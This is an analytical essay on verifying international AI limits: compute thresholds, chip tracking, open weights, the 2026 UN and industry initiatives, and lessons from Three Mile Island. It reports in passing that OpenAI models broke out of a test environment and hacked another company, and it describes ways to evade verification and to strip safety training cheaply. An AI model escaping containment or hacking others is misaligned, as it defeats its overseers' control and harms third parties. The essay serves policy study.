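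Inspectors would also need to know where the data centres are. Baker finds this manageable, since the two superpowers told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. That comparison is a little too reassuring, because each superpower also had missile submarines that would have survived an attack on those bases. A country that runs its best AI in a dozen huge data centres has no such backup. Harack and colleagues suggest researching data centres in movable containers, which inspectors could monitor without knowing exactly where they were.

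### How soon could it work?

In mid-2025, Harack and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. They thought governments could already verify an agreement to pool resources in a joint AI project. They expected rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify even after five years, because the weapons move around and armies will not let rivals study them.

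Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They outline a plausible answer to every technical problem they found, but expect cheaters to get past the chip features, network devices and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. The two forecasts are compatible, because engineers might build a device in months and then need years to learn whether a determined government could defeat it.

Confidential testing on commercial chips has been demonstrated only among willing partners. Four other proposals are still only designs: network devices for whole clusters, accounting by power meter, a neutral data centre, and tamper-proof chips that would block banned work. Whistleblowing, interviews and spying are proven methods in other fields, but it is unclear how well they would expose a secret AI project.

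Little money was going into closing these gaps. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for one family of devices in 2024, and a further $2–10 million expected for related work in 2025. Even at the top of that range, the total would be $14.1 million, enough to buy only about 470 AI chips at $30,000 each.

Baker draws some encouragement from the nuclear record. The strongest inspection systems for treaties that prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, limit American and Soviet arsenals, or ban tests have had no known major failures, though they faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. Weaker, earlier systems did fail, as in Iraq.

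Each of the strong nuclear inspection systems grew out of a weaker one. Inspections to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. The superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system for verifying AI rules that governments could expand quickly if they became more worried. Baker thinks the main difficulties would then be no worse than those that nuclear treaties overcame, but only if engineers first develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets.

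### How a fixed threshold wears out

An inspectorate also has to decide which projects to look for. In 2024 Belfield described 10²⁶ operations as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. The number of chips needed for a run of that size is 10²⁶ divided by the number of operations one chip can do in the time available.

A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), so performing 10²⁶ operations in that time would take about 29,000 chips. The rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ is roughly 40% of the maximum that Nvidia advertises for its 2022 H100 chip, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Nvidia's newer B200 has an advertised maximum of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the same numerical precision, so at 40% it would perform 9 × 10¹⁴.

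| Chips needed for 100 days | Original methods (10²⁶ operations) | Methods ten times more efficient (10²⁵ operations) |
|---|---|---|
| H100, at 4 × 10¹⁴ per second | 29,000 | 2,900 |
| B200, at 9 × 10¹⁴ per second | 13,000 | 1,300 |

Faster chips make a violation easier to hide from inspectors. A run of 10²⁶ operations still crosses the threshold, but it needs only 13,000 chips instead of 29,000.

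More efficient methods are a bigger problem, because they let a developer build an equally capable model without crossing the threshold, so even perfect inspectors would find no violation. To keep covering models of that ability, governments would have to lower the threshold to 10²⁵ and, at the rate of improvement that Ho and colleagues cited, lower it tenfold again two years later. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the European Union's AI Act already uses 10²⁵ as its threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk. Another tenfold improvement would reduce the number of B200s needed to about 130, far below the thousands of chips for which Baker and colleagues designed their checks.

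The researchers accept that inspectors could not keep a particular AI ability out of reach forever. But monitoring the most advanced projects would give governments time to prepare defences before a dangerous ability spread. If governments needed longer, they could limit chip production, at considerable cost.

### Hidden and scattered chips

Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023, according to an estimate that Baker and colleagues cite. If all of them were as fast as an H100, the 29,000 in the example would be 0.7% of that year's shipments, and 2,900 would be 0.07%. Inspectors who traced 99% of the chips could not rule out the larger run, and those who traced 99.9% could not rule out the smaller one.

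Gomes recounts that by December 2025 the US Department of Justice had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. At $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips. If one buyer had obtained them all, they would have been too few to complete the original run in 100 days but more than enough for the efficient version.

Inspectors could track random samples of new chips from the factory until their owners destroyed them. The millions of chips already sold are harder to track, although they matter less as they become outdated. Satellites can spot a large building project, and suppliers and construction workers may know about a site that satellites miss.

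Developers may also learn to spread training over many small sites. Harack and colleagues assume this will work with little loss of efficiency, and would therefore extend checks to small data centres. They add that the best gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so a strict agreement might have to cover gaming chips too. Baker and colleagues think chip tracking and whistleblowers could still expose a project split among smaller clusters. If thousands of ordinary consumer devices were enough for training, the checks on AI chips would fail and inspectors would have to rely on people to reveal the project.

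### Models that anyone can download

All these checks are weaker once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then download, run and change the model. By 2025 Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosted more than two million of them, and free programs could run the smaller ones on home computers, which are too numerous to inspect.

The changes can include removing a model's safety training. Gomes cites researchers who undid it with less than $0.20 worth of further training. They also did this to a closed model, through the service that lets customers adapt it, so keeping weights private is an incomplete defence. But the owner of a closed model can cancel an account or fix the service, whereas nobody can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them.

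A treaty could still enforce a ban on publishing the most dangerous models, since publication is easy to see and few companies could break the rule. It could also govern how large data centres use published models. But it could do very little about small-scale use, and some dangerous uses may not need much computing.

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open models may weaken oversight. Only 30 countries have public cloud data centres with AI chips, and the United States has about three-quarters of the world's capacity in large AI clusters. For many other countries, a downloaded model is the most realistic way to have AI that foreign companies do not control. If governments restrict these models without offering an alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and other channels that are harder to supervise.

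The evidence for this shift is weak. Chip smuggling shows that some chips get past export controls, but not how many more would have reached the same buyers without the controls. Gomes also cites a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Those tools were public chatbots used at work, so the survey provides little evidence of what people would do if developers stopped publishing model weights.

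Gomes proposes leaving models open and building the safeguards into chips. The chips would report what they were running and limit the computing available to uncertified work, and an international body somewhat like the IAEA would oversee the system. The approach is sensible for large data centres, but it depends on chip features that engineers have not yet made secure. Gomes acknowledges that older hardware would still run any model its owner chose, and that chips that report on their users threaten civil liberties.

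A developer can also copy some of a stronger model's abilities by training a new model on its answers, which is called distillation. Locking up the original's weights does not prevent this, because the copier needs only the answers. Companies can watch for customers who collect huge numbers of answers, and hidden marks in the text may help identify the source. If the new model were large enough to fall under a treaty, inspectors could check its declared training data for copied answers. But part of distillation's appeal is that it can produce a capable model with less computing, and a project below the treaty's threshold would not have to declare its training data.

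## What governments and AI companies have done so far

Inspectors could use these checks only if governments and companies let them in. Past conduct is the best guide to whether they would, though some kinds are stronger evidence than others. Speeches are weak evidence, because a president can praise AI safety one week and contradict it the next. Signing a document is slightly stronger evidence, because critics can quote it later. Spending money is usually stronger still, and accepting a binding duty that would be painful to obey is the strongest.

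OpenAI's 2023 call for "something like an IAEA" was weak evidence of support for a global regulator, because it committed the company to nothing. Many more people now call for a similar body.

### Speeches, and the search for a new secretary-general

During the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

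In September, UN secretary-general António Guterres warned that voluntary pauses in AI development would not solve the problem if they were uneven and nobody could verify them (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). On November 23, at a summit in Barbados, he asked governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year (the deadline is from Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

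Independent oversight would go well beyond the 2024 recommendations of the UN's advisory body, which left monitoring and verification to a possible later agency. But Guterres's list includes no penalties, and he will leave office almost eleven months before the deadline.

Countries without frontier developers have their own demands. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said at the summit that a government should be able to cut off access to a foreign company's models in an emergency, and that this should be "a condition of the sale". Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* mentions that the leaders of Finland and Norway called for control of frontier models. Neither country by itself could impose such control on American or Chinese developers.

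In September 2026, Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate to succeed António Guterres as UN Secretary-General, called for governments to regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons. She told AFP that the United States and China must reach an agreement about AI to protect humanity, but she did not propose a particular institution (Lrytas, *Kandidatė į JT vadoves*, 2026).

The Security Council has to agree on a candidate for UN secretary-general, and any of its five permanent members can block one. In mid-October, none of the seven candidates in a straw poll had the support of all five, according to ABC News' *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support* (2026). The council held its tenth poll on November 30. Arab News' *UN still hasn’t agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reported that on December 4 the council still had not agreed. It was considering eight candidates,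 and Guterres had less than a month left in his term. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has been a candidate and joined others at a UN town hall in July.

A new UN secretary-general who wanted a nuclear-style regulator for AI could bring governments together to discuss one but could not create it. The five countries that can veto the secretary-general's appointment could also veto any enforcement that an AI treaty left to the Security Council.

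### The UN's new bodies and China's alternative

In 2024 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted two resolutions on AI. The United States led the first, with more than 120 co-sponsors, and China sponsored the second, with more than 140 (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). Neither resolution is binding, which made agreement much easier.

The following year the Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's job is to give every government the same evidence. Its 40 experts began a three-year term in February 2026 and published a preliminary report in July. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher and panel co-chair, said in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. He added that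 the world lacks the right tools to govern AI, nationally or internationally.

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that it attracted delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants. Guterres said that 111 of the countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. The organisers did not intend the forum to produce a treaty. The next one is due in New York in May 2027.

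Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, helped secure the creation of both bodies. He told Stokel-Walker that the first chance to review them and perhaps give them "more teeth" will come in 2027 or 2028, so Guterres's deadline could pass before the review begins. Governments can propose a resolution at any time, but Oweke thinks the UN can do little more than host blunt discussions unless the American government is willing to rely on it. He calls persuading the American government "an extremely uphill task".

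Oweke also complains that AI companies ask governments to work together but have not taken part meaningfully in UN discussions of AI. This is slightly harsh, since people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have joined an AI commission set up by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, though joining a commission takes very little effort for a large company.

The UN's plans are also short of money. Guterres has proposed a global fund to help poorer countries build AI capacity, but Mills notes that it is unclear whether anyone will pay for it. Even if well funded, it would mostly give more countries access to AI and would not pay for inspections of frontier developers.

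China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, most of them low- and middle-income, according to Mills. The organisation emphasises technology transfer and development, and presents itself as an alternative to Western-led arrangements. This has obvious appeal for countries outside the existing international initiatives on AI governance. In 2024 the UN's advisory body found that 118 countries, overwhelmingly in the Global South, belonged to none of the main ones.

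More than 160 UN members did not sign at the launch. Sharing technology is also a much smaller concession for China than letting foreigners inspect its AI developers. The organisation could still become useful for safety if it later made its help conditional on good regulation, as Ho and colleagues suggested for a similar partnership. For now, it is weak evidence that China would accept a regulator and somewhat better evidence that China wants to lead any international body it joins.

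### The White House accord and the Paris Call

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads or senior executives of several large AI companies signed an accord at the White House. Each company promised to introduce strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to assess them, and set up a board committee to review the results. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

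Trump called the accord "morally binding". Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* points out that it is not legally enforceable, though the text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. Trump also planned a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety.

The signatories suggest the accord will not slow anyone down. Amodei wants slower development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to proceed at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). People who disagree that much can sign the same document only if it leaves the pace of development to each company. The accord could still improve safety if the auditors found serious problems and the boards acted on them.

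President Emmanuel Macron of France promoted the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign at the launch.

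Two weeks later, Macron said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call. He argued that companies should have to agree to its principles to get access to markets. If the signatories adopted this idea, it would strengthen the Call more than another dozen signatures would, because companies that refused would lose customers. Someone would also have to define the phrase "where appropriate", or a company could keep its customers by signing, even if it tested very little.

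Google and Meta signed an accord with their own government but stayed out of the Paris Call at its launch. They may have objected to its content or to the foreign governments behind it, or they may have wanted more time.

### What Washington and Beijing say and do

Trump has made incompatible statements about AI risk. In September he dismissed fears that AI could destroy humanity as a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). By early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). The last remark is the clearest guide to how the administration would respond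 to a proposed global regulator.

Yet the same administration has restricted AI companies more abruptly than many regulators would. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials found that it had similar capabilities. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these measures as having few rules and little transparency. The measures show that the US government will impose large costs on its leading companies if officials think a model threatens national security. The government kept control of all the decisions and could reverse them at any time.

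Official Chinese warnings about AI have become stronger. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

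An essay in a party journal is more significant than a professor's opinion because the party uses the journal to tell officials how to think about an issue, but it does not require China to admit inspectors.

On October 16 the Chinese government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. As AsiaOne explains in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), Chinese companies would face restrictions on deploying certain models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. The controls would exempt technology that is already public. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

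Both governments are therefore building systems to control who can obtain their AI. An international agreement could use those systems to deny technology to countries that broke its rules, much as Belfield proposes doing with chip exports. But export controls do not limit what either country builds for itself, which is what its rival most wants to know about.

### What the companies have asked for

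In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They said the world lacks the tools to slow frontier AI deliberately, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. According to Nolan, the signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The petition came after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company.

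The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They were especially worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control. Experts told Nolan that a company slowing down alone could lose ground to less cautious rivals, so the companies want a neutral way to verify that everyone else has slowed down. Governments have the same trust problem, but it would be easier to solve among a few American companies than between the United States and China.

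Amodei went further in September, when he called on developers in an essay to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said they backed the idea but did not help work out the details, according to Stokel-Walker. Endorsing a slowdown in principle commits a chief executive to little while nobody has set its start date, speed or duration.

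The three executives closest to the frontier have been more specific about institutions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares proposals that Amodei, Hassabis and Altman published within about five weeks of one another:

| | Model for the new body | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| **Amodei** | The Federal Aviation Administration | A federal agency could block a model's release from the start |
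| **Hassabis** | FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers | An industry-funded body under federal supervision would begin with voluntary reviews, which could later become a condition of market access |
| **Altman** | The IAEA | A US-led international forum would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and use access to models and markets as leverage |

All three want outside tests before release and want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach. Altman's proposal has changed since 2023, when OpenAI described an international authority without saying that one country should lead it. The newer version better reflects who controls the models and markets, but it would be harder to persuade China to accept it, because China has little reason to let an American-led body certify its companies.

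Critics told Axios that the largest companies might shape the rules to suit themselves, since a complicated certification process would be much harder for startups. The preference for American leadership raises a related concern, because a company that expects to have influence in Washington may prefer a regulator there to one it cannot influence.

### Limits on how well a model predicts text

On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

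Pachocki suggested perplexity as the yardstick. A language model gives a probability to each word that might come next in a text. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next, so better predictions mean lower perplexity. If a model gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4.

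Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit would remain effective as training methods improve, because it would still cover a model that predicted text well, however little compute its developer had used. The companies would need to test their models on the same text and make sure that none had been trained on it.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. That can make a model much more useful without making it better at predicting text, so a company near the limit could keep making its models more capable without crossing it.

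Kaplan's objection is serious, and it would apply to any limit based on a single number. A workable agreement would probably also need tests of what models can do. Still, two fierce competitors are now publishing comparable figures and arguing in public about how to measure a limit, which is more than the petition achieved. Publishing the figures puts a company at a small disadvantage, because rivals can learn from them. Having to hold back a finished model would hurt it much more.

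### Are positions converging?

Governments and companies may be gradually coming to agree. The heads of three rival companies want outside testing, American and Chinese officials both talk about AI's dangers, and most of the world's governments sent delegations to Geneva.

A more sceptical reading is that people support international oversight only while it binds nobody. If so, participation should fall as the demands on participants rise, and broadly it does:

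| Step | Who took part | What it asks of them |
|---|---|---|
| UN resolutions, 2024 | The whole General Assembly | Nothing binding |
| Global Dialogue, July 2026 | 163 countries | Attendance |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared incident alerts |
| Enforceable international limits on frontier AI | Nobody | Inspection, and penalties for violations |

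The pattern is suggestive, but Macron gave those numbers only two weeks after the Paris Call was launched, when it was still growing. Also, nobody has yet presented the United States and China with a complete treaty to sign or reject.

Anthropic's draft bill fits the sceptical reading better, since Anthropic proposed weaker oversight in it than Amodei had in his June essay. But companies have obeyed restrictions that hurt them, as Anthropic did in the summer. The European Union's members have gone further by giving the European Commission power to fine AI companies and restrict their models.

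Governments are willing to impose binding rules on companies, and EU members are even willing to share a regulator with close allies, so the sceptical reading is too strong as a general claim about binding rules. But there is no comparable evidence that the US or Chinese government would accept oversight of its own conduct by a body it did not control.

Views have converged on the dangers and the need for testing, but not on who should be in charge. The American executives want the United States to set the terms, China has founded its own organisation, and Guterres says the UN has the legitimacy to lead. Agreement about the danger could make this dispute worse, because a government that thinks AI is extremely powerful will care more about who controls it.

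### What would count as a costly commitment

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, offers another explanation for the lack of binding commitments. In October 2026 he told Lenta.ru (*Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*) that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because verification was practically impossible. Advanced projects may be secret, huge numbers of people use AI, and developers can build it into many civilian and military systems.

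These objections are strong against policing every use of AI but weaker against monitoring the largest training projects, which need thousands of chips in buildings that are hard to hide. A government that does not want inspectors also has a reason to call inspection impossible. But if Kozyulin is even partly right, the lack of a treaty does not prove that governments are unwilling to accept one, because some may want a deal but doubt that anyone could check compliance.

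Spending could help tell these explanations apart. A government that wanted an agreement but lacked the tools would have good reason to pay for them. Baker and colleagues found spending of a few million dollars a year, which is very little for a project that the petitioners consider essential.

How a government spends its money matters as well as how much it spends. In the first worked example, each state gets 5 if both are careful and 2 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 8. Suppose a state can persuade its rival to be careful only by paying some amount in advance. If it intends to keep its word, it gains by paying anything up to 3, because it ends up with 5 instead of 2. If it intends to cheat, it gains by paying anything up to 6, because it ends up with 8 instead of 2. A cheat would therefore pay any amount that an honest state would, so the rival could not tell from the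 payment alone whether the state intended to keep its word.

A commitment is much stronger evidence of a state's intentions if cheats lose more by making it than honest states do. Suppose inspectors catch a racing state half the time, and each state leaves a deposit worth 7 with a third party, which it forfeits if caught. A state that cheats on a careful rival can now expect 8 − 0.5 × 7 = 4.5, less than the 5 it would get by keeping its word. Paying for better inspection methods is evidence of honest intentions for a similar reason, because a government that planned to cheat would be helping its rival to catch it.

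The United States and China could make a commitment of this kind by letting each other's engineers install power meters in one large data centre. They would give up a little secrecy, and each would learn whether the other allowed the equipment to work. They could go further by declaring all their large data centres and accepting checks on the list. Smaller countries could adopt Macron's condition for market access and enforce it against a popular American or Chinese model, at the risk of losing access to it.

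Congress could turn the White House accord into law, with penalties for companies that ignored their auditors. That would be costly for the companies but would not commit the United States internationally. The equivalent step for OpenAI and Anthropic would be to agree on a limit, let outsiders measure their unreleased models against it, and hold back any model that exceeded it, even while a competitor outside the agreement kept going.

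## What the investigations of Three Mile Island found

Governments and companies that agreed to outside inspection of AI would still have to decide what the inspectors should look for. Several investigations examined that question for nuclear reactors in 1979, after an accident at Three Mile Island, a licensed American plant, destroyed about half of a reactor's core in a few hours. In *Three Mile Island* (2004), J. Samuel Walker, the NRC's historian, considers the accident the most important event in fifty years of American nuclear regulation.

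### The accident, hour by hour

At 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the plant's second reactor was running at 97% of full power. It had entered commercial service three months earlier. Babcock & Wilcox (B&W) had designed it to heat water in a closed loop, under enough pressure to keep the water from boiling. The loop passed its heat to a separate supply of water, which turned to steam and drove the turbine.

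The pumps for this second supply stopped at 36 seconds past four. Pressure in the reactor rose, and within eight seconds the control rods had ended the chain reaction. But the radioactive material in the fuel kept giving off heat, at first about 160 megawatts, so the core still needed water.

A relief valve had opened to let off the pressure. It should have closed about ten seconds later, but it stuck open, and the reactor's cooling water began to escape through it. When a light in the control room went out, the operators thought the valve had shut. The light showed only that the electric signal holding the valve open had stopped. The plant's owner had installed the light after the same valve failed a year earlier.

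At about 4:02 the falling pressure triggered the emergency pumps, which began adding some 1,000 gallons of water a minute. Two and a half minutes later an operator switched one pump off and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

The operators did this because a gauge showed that the pressurizer was filling with water. The pressurizer is a tank connected to the loop, and it normally holds a cushion of steam above its water. They had been trained never to let it fill completely, because without the steam a change in pressure could damage the pipes. But the stuck valve was at the top of the tank, so water was rushing into the tank on its way out, while steam formed in the rest of the loop. As the NRC explains, the reactor vessel had no water gauge because in normal operation it was always full.

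Soon after five o'clock the four main coolant pumps began to shake violently because they were pumping a mixture of steam and water. The operators shut down two at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41. The water stopped circulating, and its level fell below the top of the fuel. The fuel's metal casing began to react with the steam, which produced hydrogen and more heat.

In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of coolant escaped, more than a third of the loop's capacity. At 6:22 a.m. a supervisor who had recently arrived suspected the relief valve and closed a backup valve behind it. The plant declared a site emergency shortly before 7:00 and a general emergency at 7:24. Hydrogen burned inside the reactor building at 1:50 p.m., but the building contained it. Steady cooling resumed at 7:50 that evening.

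For years nobody knew how close the plant had come to a worse accident. One of the main inquiries calculated in 1980 that a substantial part of the core would have started melting if the valve had stayed open for another 30 to 60 minutes. Engineers lowered a camera into the vessel in 1982 and found a large hole where the top of the core had been. They later found that about half the core had melted and roughly 20 tons of it had flowed to the bottom of the steel vessel, which held.

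### Radiation and health

Investigators estimated that the plant released between 2.4 and 13 million curies of radioactive noble gases, mostly xenon. Such gases disperse quickly and the body barely absorbs them, so the release was less dangerous than its size suggests. Radioactive iodine is much more dangerous because it collects in the thyroid gland, but the plant released only about 13 to 17 curies of it. Nearly all the rest of the iodine stayed in the water and inside the buildings.

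The NRC puts the average dose to the roughly 2 million people in the area at about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Someone at the edge of the site the whole time would have received less than 100 millirem, about what people there get from natural sources in a year.

Two million people received 1 millirem each, a collective dose of 2,000 rem. On the usual cautious assumption that even tiny doses carry some risk, this would eventually cause about one fatal cancer. About 325,000 of them would die of cancer anyway, so no study could detect one more death. Health studies can therefore rule out a large error in the dose estimates, but they can't confirm that the accident killed nobody.

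Pennsylvania's health department kept a register of more than 30,000 people who had lived within five miles of the plant. It closed the register after 18 years without finding unusual trends, according to the American Nuclear Society, a professional body that supports nuclear power. The society also says more than a dozen independent studies found no abnormal number of cancers. The only effect they detected was psychological stress during and shortly after the accident.

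The one serious challenge to this consensus came in 1997, when Steve Wing and colleagues at the University of North Carolina reanalysed data that Columbia University researchers had collected. They found that lung cancer and leukaemia were more common where the plume of gas had probably been thickest. Radiation could explain the pattern only if the doses had been far higher than the official estimates. Wing thought they might have been, because monitoring in the first days was patchy. Most other researchers disagreed, and the thousands of milk, soil, water and air samples that government agencies collected contained only very low levels of radioactive material from the accident.

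### The Kemeny and Rogovin inquiries

Two weeks after the accident, President Carter set up the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), known as the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Its twelve members included a state governor, the head of the steelworkers' union, a professor of nuclear engineering and a resident of Middletown, the nearest town. Congress gave it the power to compel testimony, but it could only recommend changes, not order them. Over six months it took more than 150 formal depositions, heard witnesses under oath and collected enough documents to fill 300 feet of shelves.

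The NRC also commissioned an inquiry into the accident and its own part in it. It hired an outside lawyer, Mitchell Rogovin, to lead the work. Although many of the investigators were NRC employees and could have been lenient, the team found the agency badly in need of management. It concluded in January 1980 that the main weaknesses in reactor safety were in management rather than hardware.

Other investigations had blamed operator error. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency pumps running, but thought their error explained very little. Their training had prepared them for normal operation, not for a confusing emergency, and the written procedures were so unclear that they could follow them and still take the wrong action.

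The control room's design made the accident worse. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. The tank collecting the escaping water had gauges behind a seven-foot panel, out of the operators' sight. The printer that listed the alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind.

The commission's harshest findings were about attitudes. Regulators and companies had studied the break of a huge pipe in great detail, and assumed that a plant that could survive this could survive anything smaller. But machines have to respond to a huge break because it needs a response within seconds, while a small leak develops slowly enough for people to make mistakes. Small failures are also much more common, yet the NRC and the industry had paid them little attention.

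The Kemeny Commission also thought the NRC's rules had become so long and complicated that they could reduce safety. Companies put immense effort into complying, and people came to treat compliance as proof that a plant was safe. This finding counts against trying to improve AI safety mainly by writing more rules. The commission wanted the regulator and the companies to keep asking whether their precautions were enough, but it did not want weaker regulation.

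Emergency planning was poor at every level. The National Academies' *Three Mile Island and Bhopal* recounts that the NRC's emergency centre was two rooms where senior staff could gather, with a noisy telephone line to the plant and no detailed information about it. The agency had not decided in advance whom to send to the plant or how they would work with its staff.

A misinterpreted radiation reading nearly caused an unnecessary evacuation. On March 30, a helicopter measured 1,200 millirem an hour directly above one of the plant's vents. NRC officials near Washington had just calculated the same number for the ground outside the plant, and they took the reading as confirmation. They advised evacuating everyone for miles around, although local evacuation plans covered only five miles. The governor instead advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave.

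### The warning from Davis-Besse

The same chain of failures had already happened once, on September 24, 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a B&W reactor. The plant lost the water supply to its steam generators, the relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer filled, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling.

| | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
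| **Reactor power at the start** | 9% | 97% |
| **Time the valve stayed open** | About 20 minutes | 2 hours 22 minutes |
| **Operators cut emergency cooling** | Yes | Yes |
| **Damage to the core** | None | About half melted |

The Ohio operators spotted the open valve sooner. They also had much less heat to remove, because the reactor had been running at low power.

B&W sent an engineer, Joseph Kelly, to find out what had happened. On November 1, 1977, Kelly wrote to several colleagues suggesting that the company tell its customers when it was safe to reduce emergency cooling. The one reply he received defended what the operators had done.

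Kelly then went to Bert Dunn, who led the company's analysis of emergency cooling. In February 1978 Dunn wrote to B&W's licensing manager that operators at a plant running at full power could have uncovered the core. He proposed letting operators stop the emergency pumps only when another cooling system had taken over and run steadily for ten minutes, or when pressure and temperature had both returned to normal. He called the matter very serious and asked for prompt action.

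Other B&W staff worried that this rule might make operators overfill the system. In August 1978 Don Hallman, a manager in the department that dealt with customers, asked Bruce Karrasch, who ran Kelly's unit, to settle the question. Karrasch treated the request as routine, and Hallman never got a written answer. B&W had still not sent the instructions when the Three Mile Island accident happened, 13 months after Dunn's warning.

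Others besides Dunn saw the danger. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had worked out that the pressurizer gauge could mislead operators during a small leak, and B&W received his analysis in the spring of 1978. A reviewer at the NRC had made a similar point in an internal memo that January. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, spent months raising concerns about Davis-Besse before taking them to two of the agency's commissioners on March 22, 1979, six days before the accident.

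One of the two, John Ahearne, asked NRC staff that July about newspaper reports that B&W's studies of Davis-Besse contained information other operators should have had. Denton (1980) responded to one of his questions the following January in *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse*. The NRC also accused B&W of breaking the rules on reporting safety problems, citing an engineer's memo from November 1977.

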